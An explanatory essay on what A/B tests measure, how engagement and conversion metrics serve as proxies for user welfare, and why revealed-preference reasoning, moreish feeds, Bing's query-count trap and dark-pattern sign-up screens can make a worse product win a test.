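# A/B testing, proxy metrics and what users want

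## What does an A/B test measure?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly splits its users into two groups, gives each group a different version of a product, and compares what the groups do. Version A, the control, is normally the current product. Version B, the treatment, contains the change being tested, such as a new button colour, a reworked ranking algorithm or an offer of free shipping. *A/B Testing at Scale* (Deng, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to experiments that the statistician Ronald Fisher ran at an English agricultural station in the 1920s. The web made such experiments easier to run, because a website can show different pages to different visitors and record every click. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Individuals can run them too, as YouTube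 lets people who upload videos test different titles and thumbnails. *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026) quotes a company executive's count of more than 40 million such experiments since 2024.

An A/B test measures a difference in users' recorded behaviour. Companies often conclude that users prefer the winning version, but that conclusion needs further argument.

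### One test from start to finish

Suppose a news site tests whether a new style of headline draws more people into its top story, using 200,000 users. A program scrambles each user's account number into an effectively random one, which it uses to assign half of the users to version A and half to version B. The same account number always gives the same result, so returning users see the same version. Both versions run over the same days, so a slow weekend or a big news event affects both groups alike.

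The site keeps a behavioural log, a record of what each user saw and did. An analyst uses the log to compute a metric, a number that can be compared between the versions. Here the metric is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the item. Suppose each user sees the headline once. In the control group, 5,000 of 100,000 users click, or 5.0%. In the treatment group, 5,200 of 100,000 do, or 5.2%.

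The estimated effect of the new headline is the difference between the two averages, 0.2 percentage points. In relative terms that is a gain, or "lift", of 4%. But two random groups would differ a little even if both had seen the same page, so the analyst needs to know how large a gap luck alone tends to produce. The standard error measures this:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00098, or about 0.1 percentage points.

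Dividing the effect by its standard error gives z, which is about 2 here. If the new headline made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 4% of the time. That probability is the p-value. By convention, a p-value under 5% counts as statistically significant, so this result just qualifies. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.01 to 0.39 points, or from almost no gain to nearly double the estimate.

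Under the usual rule the site now ships version B, which means making it the default for everyone.

### What the result establishes

The strength of the method lies in the random assignment. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, show what goes wrong without it. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Nobody concludes that Microsoft should add crashes: heavy users run into more errors, and heavy users also stay. In a randomised test only chance decides who gets version B, so heavy and light users end up in both groups in similar proportions. If the gap in clicks is not luck, the headline caused it. (This assumes that the groups do not affect each other, which often fails on a social network, where a treated user's posts reach friends in the control group.)

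The probability that a significant result is due to luck depends on how often new ideas work, so it can't be read from the p-value alone. Most new ideas don't work. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. Across several companies, Kohavi and colleagues put the median success rate at 10%. They calculate that at that rate, 22% of significant results are false positives, even when each test is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

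The invented test, with 100,000 users per version, is smaller than a standard rule of thumb recommends. The rule sets the number of users needed in each version at 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the metric (how much it varies from user to user) and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For a click-through rate of 5% and an effect of 0.2 points, that is 190,000 users per version. With 100,000, the site had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of that size, and the risk of a false positive rises to roughly 30%. A careful team would repeat the test before relying on the result.

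Small tests also exaggerate effects, because only a chance overestimate is large enough to reach statistical significance. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised click-through by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the websites of a theme park and two Norwegian retail chains, with a total of more than 7 million users. Their combined estimate was a 0.21% increase, which they could not distinguish from zero.

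Suppose, though, that the news site reruns its test and the 0.2-point difference holds up. The site then knows that the new headlines cause about 200 extra clicks per 100,000 users, but it doesn't know why. The new headlines may be clearer, so that more people spotted a story they wanted to read, or vaguer, so that people had to click to find out what the story was about. Both explanations produce the same 5.2%, but readers are plainly better off only under the first. A test on 10 million people would reduce the uncertainty about clicks but wouldn't show whether readers are better off.

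### Proxies

A proxy metric is one that stands in for something harder to measure. The news site would like to measure how satisfied or well informed its readers are, but it counts clicks instead. Most standard industry metrics are proxies when companies use them to judge the user's experience.

Engagement is the broadest of them and covers any recorded use of a product, including clicks, likes, shares and time spent. In *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a paper from Google, Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu (2010) write that the word normally refers to "behavioral proxies" for a user's involvement. The conversion rate is the share of visitors who take an action the company wants, such as signing up or buying. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. Rodden and colleagues describe one version, the percentage of a given week's users who are still using the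 product weekly three months later.

These numbers can be ambiguous even when they are accurate. Rodden and colleagues point out that page views for a feature may rise because people like it, or because a confusing design makes them click around looking for a way out. In a less obvious case from 2008, Microsoft tested a change to the Hotmail link on the home page of MSN, its web portal, so that the email service opened in a new browser tab instead of replacing the page. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that engagement rose by 8.9% among the users who opened Hotmail, while most changes move it by less than 1%. A later test with 2.7 million Americans gave similar results. But engagement here meant clicks on the MSN home page, which the change left open in the original tab. People may well have found this convenient, but they may also have clicked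 on the page simply because it was still open.

### From many metrics to one decision

A real test produces hundreds of metrics, and some go up while others go down, so somebody has to decide beforehand which of them count. The overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, is the metric or weighted set of metrics that decides which version wins. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe two conflicting requirements: the metrics must respond within the test's short duration, and the company should believe that its OEC drives long-term goals. Kohavi and Longbotham argue that profit doesn't meet the second requirement, since raising prices increases profit this month but may drive customers away later. For a search engine, they favour sessions per user, which measures how often people return.

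A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse for a version to ship. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test in which Bing, Microsoft's search engine, added extra links to its advertisements. Revenue went up, but the pages loaded more slowly and the user metrics fell, probably because the ads took up more room. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per search. That version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with a neutral effect on users.

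*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book, describes Bing's best-known test. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening each ad's headline by adding the first line of text below it. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and nobody worked on it for more than six months, until a developer saw that it would be easy to code and started a test. Within hours an automatic alarm went off because revenue looked too high, which usually means a bug such as double billing. But there was no bug, and revenue had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the key user-experience metrics. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

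The revenue effect is about as well established as such findings get, even allowing for the account coming from insiders (Kohavi founded Microsoft's experimentation team). The evidence about users is weaker. "Without significant harm" means that the test could not distinguish any harm from noise. Sessions per user, one of the measures that Bing weighed against revenue, takes more users than most metrics to detect the same percentage change, and Kohavi and Longbotham note that running a test longer does not improve its precision the way it does for a click-through rate. The repeated tests make a large loss unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. Nothing in the reported result suggests that searchers gained. Longer headlines may have helped them find useful ads, or may have drawn clicks that would otherwise have gone to the unpaid results.

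Some companies have since made the guardrail stricter by requiring evidence that the metric has not fallen too far. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that the music service Spotify uses. At least one success metric must show a significant improvement, and every guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test, which means the data must rule out a fall larger than a margin set beforehand. If the margin is 1%, the whole plausible range for the effect must lie above −1%. A small, noisy test therefore fails the guardrail, whereas under the looser standard it would have passed because there was no clear evidence of a fall. Spotify also checks for a significant decline in any metric and for faults in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size. In the paper's example, a team tries to increase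 the minutes of music that people play and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts.

Schultzberg and colleagues prefer such a rule to a single OEC, which they think requires long research to design and can be hard for experimenters to interpret. Either approach protects only what someone chose to measure. Podcast minutes are also a proxy, and a change that wasted listeners' time evenly across music and podcasts would pass.

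*AgentX* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges A/B tests on a recommender system, which picks the items each user sees. The agent gives a verdict of keep, extend or discard. It blocks a version if a guardrail metric falls severely and refers moderate falls to a human reviewer. It still uses metrics and thresholds chosen in advance for each line of business.

### Watching instead of asking

Many companies survey their users, but measuring behaviour has practical advantages. The product logs what people do as they use it, so adding another measurement takes almost no extra work and results arrive in days. The log also covers every user, not only those who would answer a survey. If 2% of the news site's users answered a yes-or-no question about whether they were satisfied, each version would get 2,000 answers. With opinion evenly split, the rule of thumb given earlier implies that the survey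 could reliably detect only shifts of about 4.5 percentage points or more. Most product changes have far smaller effects. Kohavi and colleagues put the typical lift below 1%, but effects of that size can be worth a lot of money. Kohavi and Thomke report that at Bing, each tenth of a second in loading time changed revenue by 0.6%.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. The inference holds only under certain conditions, such as that people knew what they were choosing between. Neither kind of preference is the same as welfare, meaning how well off a person is. Survey answers also need interpreting. When Google redesigned its personalised home page, satisfaction scores in the weekly survey dropped and then recovered, which Rodden and colleagues attributed to a temporary dislike of change.

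A proxy can also become less reliable the more it is used to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Repeated A/B testing makes the metric a target. When the news site runs its first headline test, clicks may be a fair guide to what readers find interesting, because nobody has yet written headlines to win clicks. After a few hundred rounds of keeping whatever scores highest, the surviving headlines are the ones that get clicked for any reason, and a high click-through rate is much weaker evidence that a story was worth reading.

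## When does behaviour reveal a preference?

Economists were inferring what people want from what they do long before the web. Until 1938, they explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe. That year the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He wanted to define a preference by the choice itself.

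Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the basic rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the shopper should not buy the other bundle on a later day when the original one is affordable too. Suppose bundle X is four coffees and a sandwich, and bundle Y is one coffee and two sandwiches. Coffee costs $2 and a sandwich $5, so X costs $13 and Y costs $12. A shopper who buys X could have afforded Y, and so reveals a preference for X. If coffee then goes up to $4, X costs $21 and Y costs $14. A shopper who spends $14 on Y doesn't violate the axiom, because $14 is not enough to buy X. But if coffee falls to $1, X costs $9 and Y costs $11, so a shopper who buys Y violates the axiom.

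Later economists extended the rule to long chains of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat identified the exact condition under which some utility function could explain every purchase on a finite list. These tests check for consistency, so someone who buys the same useless medicine every month passes them. They also require the observer to know what else the shopper could have bought, which matters a great deal for A/B tests.

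In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that a choice also reflects a person's beliefs, sense of duty and habits. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's best-known example, in which a guest leaves the last apple on the table to avoid looking greedy but would happily have taken one from a full bowl. The guest chooses "no apple" over "apple" in one case and the opposite in the other, which violates the weak axiom but is not irrational. Sen also described "commitment", in which people do something because they think they ought to, even if it leaves them worse off. A person may "like" every photo of a cousin's wedding online for that reason. Beliefs matter even more, because a click on a headline shows at most that the reader wanted the story they expected from it.

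According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never followed Samuelson in rejecting explanations that appeal to mental states. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find the behaviourist view still influential and argue against it. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists can't see but infer from what they can observe. On this view, behaviour is evidence about a preference, and that evidence can be good or bad.

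### Where choices and interests part

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make behaviour a poor guide to normative preferences, its term for the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. Its evidence comes mostly from savings and investment, but each condition has a close equivalent online.

People often accept whatever default someone else has set for them. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies instead enrolled everyone who didn't object, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The employees' taste for saving is unlikely to have changed that much. Similarly, a video service that starts the next episode automatically counts another episode as watched for everyone who doesn't stop it.

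Complexity leads people to put off a decision, avoid the complicated option or misjudge it. Beshears and colleagues cite a finding that participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds offered. A cookie banner with one button for "accept all" and another that opens a page of forty switches will collect many acceptances, but they are weak evidence of how people feel about tracking.

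Inexperience matters because people learn from feedback. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee once cuts the chance of paying it the next month by a third. Some choices give no such feedback. A person who looks up the symptoms of a rare illness and clicks on a confident but wrong page may never find out that it was wrong.

Marketing can change what people choose without improving what they get. Funds that track the same index of 500 American companies charge fees that differ tenfold, and better service doesn't explain the gap. On a shopping site, a sponsored product may sell well only because the seller paid for the top position.

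The last condition is a delay between costs and benefits. Suppose an online lesson takes effort worth 4 units and brings benefits worth 6 a day later, and a person gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. A week ahead, the effort and the benefits both count half, so the lesson is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the person plans to do it. On the evening itself, the effort counts in full, so the lesson is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person watches short clips instead. The plan and the evening's choice reveal conflicting preferences, but a viewing log records only the evening's choice.

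Beshears and colleagues point out that random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, while mistakes in the same direction do not. An A/B test removes some of these shared mistakes, because an error that both versions cause equally drops out of the difference between them. But if version B causes more errors, through autoplay or a misleading headline, the extra errors become part of the measured effect and look like a preference for B.

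### Nobody chooses between A and B

Even if every user were attentive, patient and well informed, an A/B test would not show which version they prefer, because the company assigns each user a version and nobody chooses between the two. The weak axiom of revealed preference compares an option that someone took with another that the same person could have taken, and users in the test could not have taken the other version.

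Users choose what to do within the version they get, such as whether to click, scroll past or leave. To infer from those choices which version users prefer, the company has to assume that more activity means more value. Suppose a site prints a recipe on one page in version A and spreads it over three pages in version B. Cooks with version B would rather open the next page than stop halfway through the recipe, so each click reveals a genuine preference. Version B gets three times as many page views, even though every cook would have preferred version A.

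Some metrics come closer to a real choice. A user who stops visiting has picked something else over the product, so if version B loses more users than version A, that counts against B. Economists have gone further and paid people to quit a service, which puts a price on staying. The standard test doesn't let people try both versions and pick one, but a company could add that step to get the comparison that Samuelson's theory needs.

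Even a perfect measure of value would leave open who gains. Suppose a news site could read off exactly how much a week of each version is worth to its users, in dollars, and tested a feed with less local news:

| Users | Share | Value of version A | Value of version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who come for local news | 20% | $10.00 | $6.00 | −$4.00 |
| Everyone else | 80% | $5.00 | $6.50 | +$1.50 |
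| Average | 100% | $6.00 | $6.40 | +$0.40 |

Version B can win an A/B test by almost 7% while a fifth of users lose 40% of what they had. Each person sees only one version, so the test estimates the difference between averages, not the effect on any individual. An analyst can identify the users who lose only if the log records the trait that sets them apart. A higher average also doesn't mean that most users are better off. If version B is worth $10 more to one user in ten and $1 less to each of the other nine, the average rises by 10 cents while 90% of users lose.

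### What a log entry leaves open

A behavioural log might record that a user opened a post about a road closure at 11.14 pm and kept it on screen for 40 seconds. The user may live nearby and want the details, or the post may have been so badly written that it took two readings to find out which road it meant. The user may have been angry at the council or at the person who wrote the post. They may have opened it by accident just before putting the phone down to answer the door. Or they may open whatever is at the top of the feed every night before going to sleep.

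A ranking system that treats all five as interest will show more posts about road closures, which would suit the first user but might annoy the others. The log doesn't record what the user expected, how the user felt, whether the 40 seconds seemed well spent afterwards, or what the user would have picked from a wider selection. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that the options on offer limit behaviour. Someone who settles for the least bad of ten clips can leave the same record as someone who found the right one at once.

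In an A/B test, slips and habits matter less if they occur equally often in both groups. The comparison becomes misleading when the new version changes how often people act for reasons other than preference. Larger buttons get more accidental taps, which count as clicks. Sharper headlines may make more people angry, and the extra time they spend reading as a result counts the same as any other reading time.

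Ashton and Franklin raise two further difficulties. First, a recommender system may change people's tastes while learning them, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned what users like or has changed their behaviour in ways that raise its score. Second, people have preferences about their own preferences. With a guilty pleasure, for example, someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and watching it to the end reveals only the enjoyment.

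### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a user who may keep consuming something they would rather stop consuming. It opens with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad with more confidence. The paper uses the model to study what happens to a platform that, like the host, sincerely wants to please its users but sees only how much they consume.

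In the model, the user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos, one after another. Two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If the item doesn't appeal, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its wishes as the user's true preferences. Four quantities describe the situation:

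- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call it moreishness.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.

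A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, by the same arithmetic that makes a die take six throws on average to show a six. Each of those items brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user stays only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W in lost time and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

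expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected utility is negative, the reflective self stays away and both numbers are zero.

The formulas show how session length can mislead. Suppose a platform's current feed has p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and v = 2, with W = 1. The platform tries two new feeds, a "crisps" feed that is harder to stop using and a "salad" feed that holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

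| | Current feed | Crisps feed | Salad feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreishness, p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Continued interest, q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Value per item, v | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Engagement (all items) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Utility | 4 | 1 | 7 |

An A/B test of either new feed against the current one would show sessions 50% longer on average. But the salad feed raises utility from 4 to 7, while the crisps feed cuts it to 1. Return visits wouldn't distinguish the two new feeds either, because all three feeds have positive utility, so the user keeps coming back.

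If the platform makes the crisps feed still more moreish, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6. There the average session is 10 items and utility is exactly zero. One step further and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern when only moreishness changes: engagement is highest at the point where the user gets nothing out of visiting. A company that moved towards that point in small steps, with a test at each, would see a string of wins followed by an abrupt departure. (Real users would reach their limits at different times, so the company might see only a slow leak.)

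A moreish feed can be good for users, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and an item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Utility then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55. Beyond that, the extra unwanted items outweigh the extra enjoyment, and utility falls to zero at about p = 0.9, which is again where engagement peaks. Increasing engagement therefore benefits the user up to p = 0.55, but session lengths don't show when utility starts to fall.

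Higher engagement can also come with lower utility when the user has no impulsive self (p = 0). In a concise series of repair videos with v = 5 and q = 0.5, the user watches two videos and gains 8. In a padded series with v = 2 and q = 0.8, the user watches five and gains only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging feed falls short of the best one for the user only if it is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with items that are worth less.

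Engagement is therefore a good target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Their theorem limits the loss of utility in that case. If p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed holds users for five items, choosing the most engaging feed loses at most about 0.6 units of utility out of roughly 5.

Whether a feature helps users depends on the content around it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item that hooks nobody, has little value and leaves the user's interest intact. If a reminder with p and v at 0 and q at 1 replaces every tenth item in the crisps feed, engagement drops from 9 items to about 8.1 and utility rises from 1 to almost 1.9. In the current feed, whose users already had little trouble stopping, the same change raises engagement from 6 items to about 6.4 and lowers utility from 4 to 3.6.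 A company that decided by session length would therefore reject the reminders where they help and adopt them where they do harm.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this can happen, but they don't estimate p or q for any actual platform. They also assume that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them, which is doubtful for an app that people open out of habit. Siding with the reflective self is also a judgement about welfare. Someone who thinks an unplanned evening of silly videos can be good would count some of those "unwanted" items differently. Even without that judgement, we can conclude that the same rise in session length is compatible with a large gain or a large loss by the user's own reflective standards.

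### Users who try to steer

People know that feeds respond to them, and some behave accordingly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extended the model to such users. In this version, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays. The algorithm infers the user's likely type from what they accept and recommends whatever should produce the most engagement.

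One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose the singer's songs keep this person listening for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. The algorithm will keep offering the singer unless the listener refuses more than half the time, which brings the expected listening time below 10 minutes. With each refusal, the listener misses a song they would have enjoyed. Steering the algorithm is even harder because it starts from data on all listeners, many of whom do want the singer.

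Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the listener plans. Shirali proves that users can bring the recommendations into line with their interests if they plan beyond a critical horizon, and otherwise end up serving the algorithm's objective. This horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can signal disinterest in a way that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else for them, because a person who only mildly minds won't bother.

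Like the earlier model, this one is theoretical and assumes the algorithm has perfect information about its users' strategies. But it shows that a skipped song in the log, normally counted as a sign of dislike, can have another explanation. In this model, the listener likes the song and skips it to influence what comes next.

### Counting choices without weighing them

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for users who have no inner conflict and always choose the option they value most. The platform shows each user two items at a time, and engagement means picking either one over doing something else. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone. Niche items have a high value for a few users and a slightly negative value for the rest.

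When fans of niche content are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items. Fans will usually click on something popular, and a click counts the same whether the user is mildly entertained or delighted. The platform never finds out who the fans are, because it never shows them anything niche. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then switches to two popular ones if the user's choices suggest no special interest.

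If popular items are worth 1 unit and the platform gives each interaction 1% less weight than the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%. The loss comes early and is 10.6% in the first round, so a short A/B test would make the mixed policy look much worse than it is.

The size of the gain depends heavily on Besbes and colleagues' assumption that the average value of niche content is zero, which means that the rarer the fans, the more each of them must love it. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 units to each of them and −1 to everyone else. Almost all of the 53% gain goes to those fans. Their strong tastes also make them easy to identify, since they choose the niche item almost every time. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that didn't know the values in advance. When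 few users valued niche content, mixing it in at the start still increased utility substantially while reducing engagement very little. These results don't establish how large the gain would be on a real service, but they do show that a platform can fail people who choose perfectly well, because the record of a choice doesn't include how much it mattered to them.

### The case for trusting choices

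*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) concludes that people's choices sometimes promote their welfare. Choices can still be good evidence of what people want, because a person who spends an hour on a site gives up an hour of something else, while a person who tells a survey that they would rather read about science gives up nothing. Economists have long dismissed what people say about themselves as "cheap talk" for this reason. Beshears and colleagues think this goes too far, since statements also help to predict behaviour, but they agree that nobody should take what people say at face value.

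If a company decides that its users watch too much comedy and would be better off with documentaries, its staff are substituting their own idea of a good evening for that of millions of other people. Beshears and colleagues worry about arrogance and corruption in governments that overrule people's choices in this way, and say they would choose consumer autonomy over paternalism "without hesitation". They accept advice and defaults that people can refuse, but only where several kinds of evidence agree about what people want. Where the evidence conflicts, they want the government to withdraw.

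A platform can't withdraw in quite that way, because it has to put the items in some order. Ordering them by engagement is not the same as respecting users' choices, because the company picked the version and users only responded to it. Respect for autonomy better supports letting people choose between feeds.

Beshears and colleagues describe a firm that dropped the default for its savings plan and told new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join. About 95% made a choice, some after repeated reminders. Enrolment was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, slightly nearer to the automatic rate. A platform that asked people to pick a feed after a week with each would learn which one they choose when asked, which its A/B tests can't show. It would still have to decide how much weight to give that choice if people consistently behaved differently afterwards.

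## How can a worse product win an A/B test?

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct queries each than the control group, and Microsoft earned over 30% more revenue from each of them. Kohavi and five colleagues described the case in a 2012 paper, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its main title with Kohavi's later book. Two of the executives' top long-term goals for Bing were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. The bug appeared to advance both. (If revenue per user rises by 30% and queries per user by 10%, revenue per query rises by about 18%.)

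People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results around them. As with a price rise, the extra money would have lasted only until users started to leave.

The bug was so bad that anyone who looked at the results could see they were worse. If someone had instead made a subtle ranking change that left answers slightly harder to find, queries and revenue would probably have risen less, and no one could have detected the mistake from either number.

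### Splitting the query count

Bing couldn't simply reverse the goal and reward fewer queries, because people also search less when they give up on a search engine. The paper's solution was to split the monthly total into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends once the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes.

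Queries per session should go down, but only if people still find what they came for, since someone who gives up after one search also has a short session. Sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back with their next question. Bing made this metric a key component of its OEC. The number of users should go up too, but an A/B test can't show whether it will, because the experimenters decide how many users get each version.

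Suppose a search engine tries two rankings for a month, and version B makes answers harder to find:

| | Version A | Version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.8 | −2% |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.3 | +15% |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22.54 | +12.7% |

Version B brought in about 254,000 extra queries, so a team targeting query volume would ship it. But its users came back slightly less often and made more queries per session. The extra queries per session could have a harmless explanation, such as people exploring a subject in more depth, but that is harder to believe when the same people also visited less often.

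The loss of sessions is much harder to detect than the gain in queries. Suppose the standard deviation is 40 for queries per user and 15 for sessions per user. By the earlier rule of thumb, 16σ²/δ², a test needs about 4,000 users per version to detect the extra 2.54 queries, but 90,000 to detect the missing 0.2 sessions. With 20,000 users per version, the team would almost certainly see the gain and probably miss the loss.

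The loss may also grow after the test ends. If version B drives away an extra 1% of users every month, total queries will be back below their original level after a year.

The remedy rests on the assumption, stated openly in the paper, that a better experience will eventually bring in more users. This is reasonable for a search engine, because people arrive with a question and can take it to a competitor. The assumption is weaker for a product people open out of habit. In the model of crisps and salad, users kept coming back to a feed that gave them a quarter of the value they had before.

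The paper applies the same reasoning to search engines that advertise elsewhere to attract users. A company that bids the most for ads that lead to the longest search sessions may be paying extra to send people to mediocre results.

### Pop-up ads and miscounted clicks

Amazon had a similar problem without any bug. Greg Linden, a former employee, recalled in a blog post about the Bing paper that pop-up ads had won A/B tests there. The ads stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were damaging customers' long-term happiness. They were also damaging revenue, so Amazon had acted against its own interests by following the tests. A pop-up ad earns money on the day it appears, but the customers it annoys buy less later, perhaps after the test has ended.

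Linden gives no figures and doesn't explain how the staff established the harm, so this is much weaker evidence than the Bing case. Google later ran long experiments to measure similar delayed effects from the ads on its search pages.

Sometimes a metric rises even though users haven't changed their behaviour. In another test from the 2012 paper, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. The site counted a click when the user's browser sent it a small message, and browsers often cancel such messages as the user leaves the page. In Safari, the losses sometimes exceeded 50%. The delay gave more messages time to get through, so the slower version appeared more popular.

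New features can also attract a burst of clicks from curious users, which fades if the feature isn't useful. Such errors aren't rare. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe twelve ways to misread a change in a metric, all of which they had seen repeatedly across thousands of experiments at Microsoft.

### Sign-up screens

A conversion seems like stronger evidence than a click, because the user has agreed to something and may have to pay for it. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how much the design of a sign-up screen affects whether people agree. They offered American survey participants a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. One group saw a plain offer, and the other two saw versions with "dark patterns", which are designs that push people towards choices they would not otherwise make. The mild version made declining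 less convenient than accepting, and the aggressive version added further obstacles to declining. Participants believed the offer was real until the researchers explained the deception at the end.

Strahilevitz (2022) gave the acceptance rates in slides for California's privacy regulator:

| Sign-up screens | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who dropped out count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
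| Plain offer | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive screens would easily win an A/B test that used the conversion rate as its OEC. But people were assigned to the screens at random, so only about 11% of the aggressive group would have accepted the plain offer. Even with drop-outs counted as refusals, 37% of that group signed up, and the design accounts for at least 26 of those 37 percentage points. So at least 70% of the people who signed up under the aggressive version, and at least 56% under the mild version, would have turned down the plain offer.

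The gap between 42% and 37% implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group left before the end, compared with hardly anyone in the control group. A company could see these drop-outs in its own logs. The mild version would be harder to catch, since it more than doubled sign-ups and drove away only about one person in 25.

The experiment doesn't prove that every extra sign-up was a mistake. Some people may need a push to do something sensible, which was perhaps true of the employees who joined their savings plan only under automatic enrolment. But we can't tell from the sign-ups whether that happened here, because the push produced them.

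Such designs may also harm some people more than others. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to them, although other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to spot them.

### Subscriptions that nobody reconsiders

Automatic renewal can turn one decision to sign up into years of payments. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated how many subscribers would stay if they had to decide again. They used records from a large American payment network for ten popular services, in fields such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it, but when a bank replaces the customer's card, the subscription usually ends unless the customer enters the new details.

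The economists followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose holders got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by an average of 2 percentage points. In the two months around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. The drop appeared at all ten services, though its size varied greatly.

Some people might just have moved the subscription to another card. To check this, Einav and colleagues looked at what else people bought with the same account. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after the replacement, so people had not abandoned the account in general.

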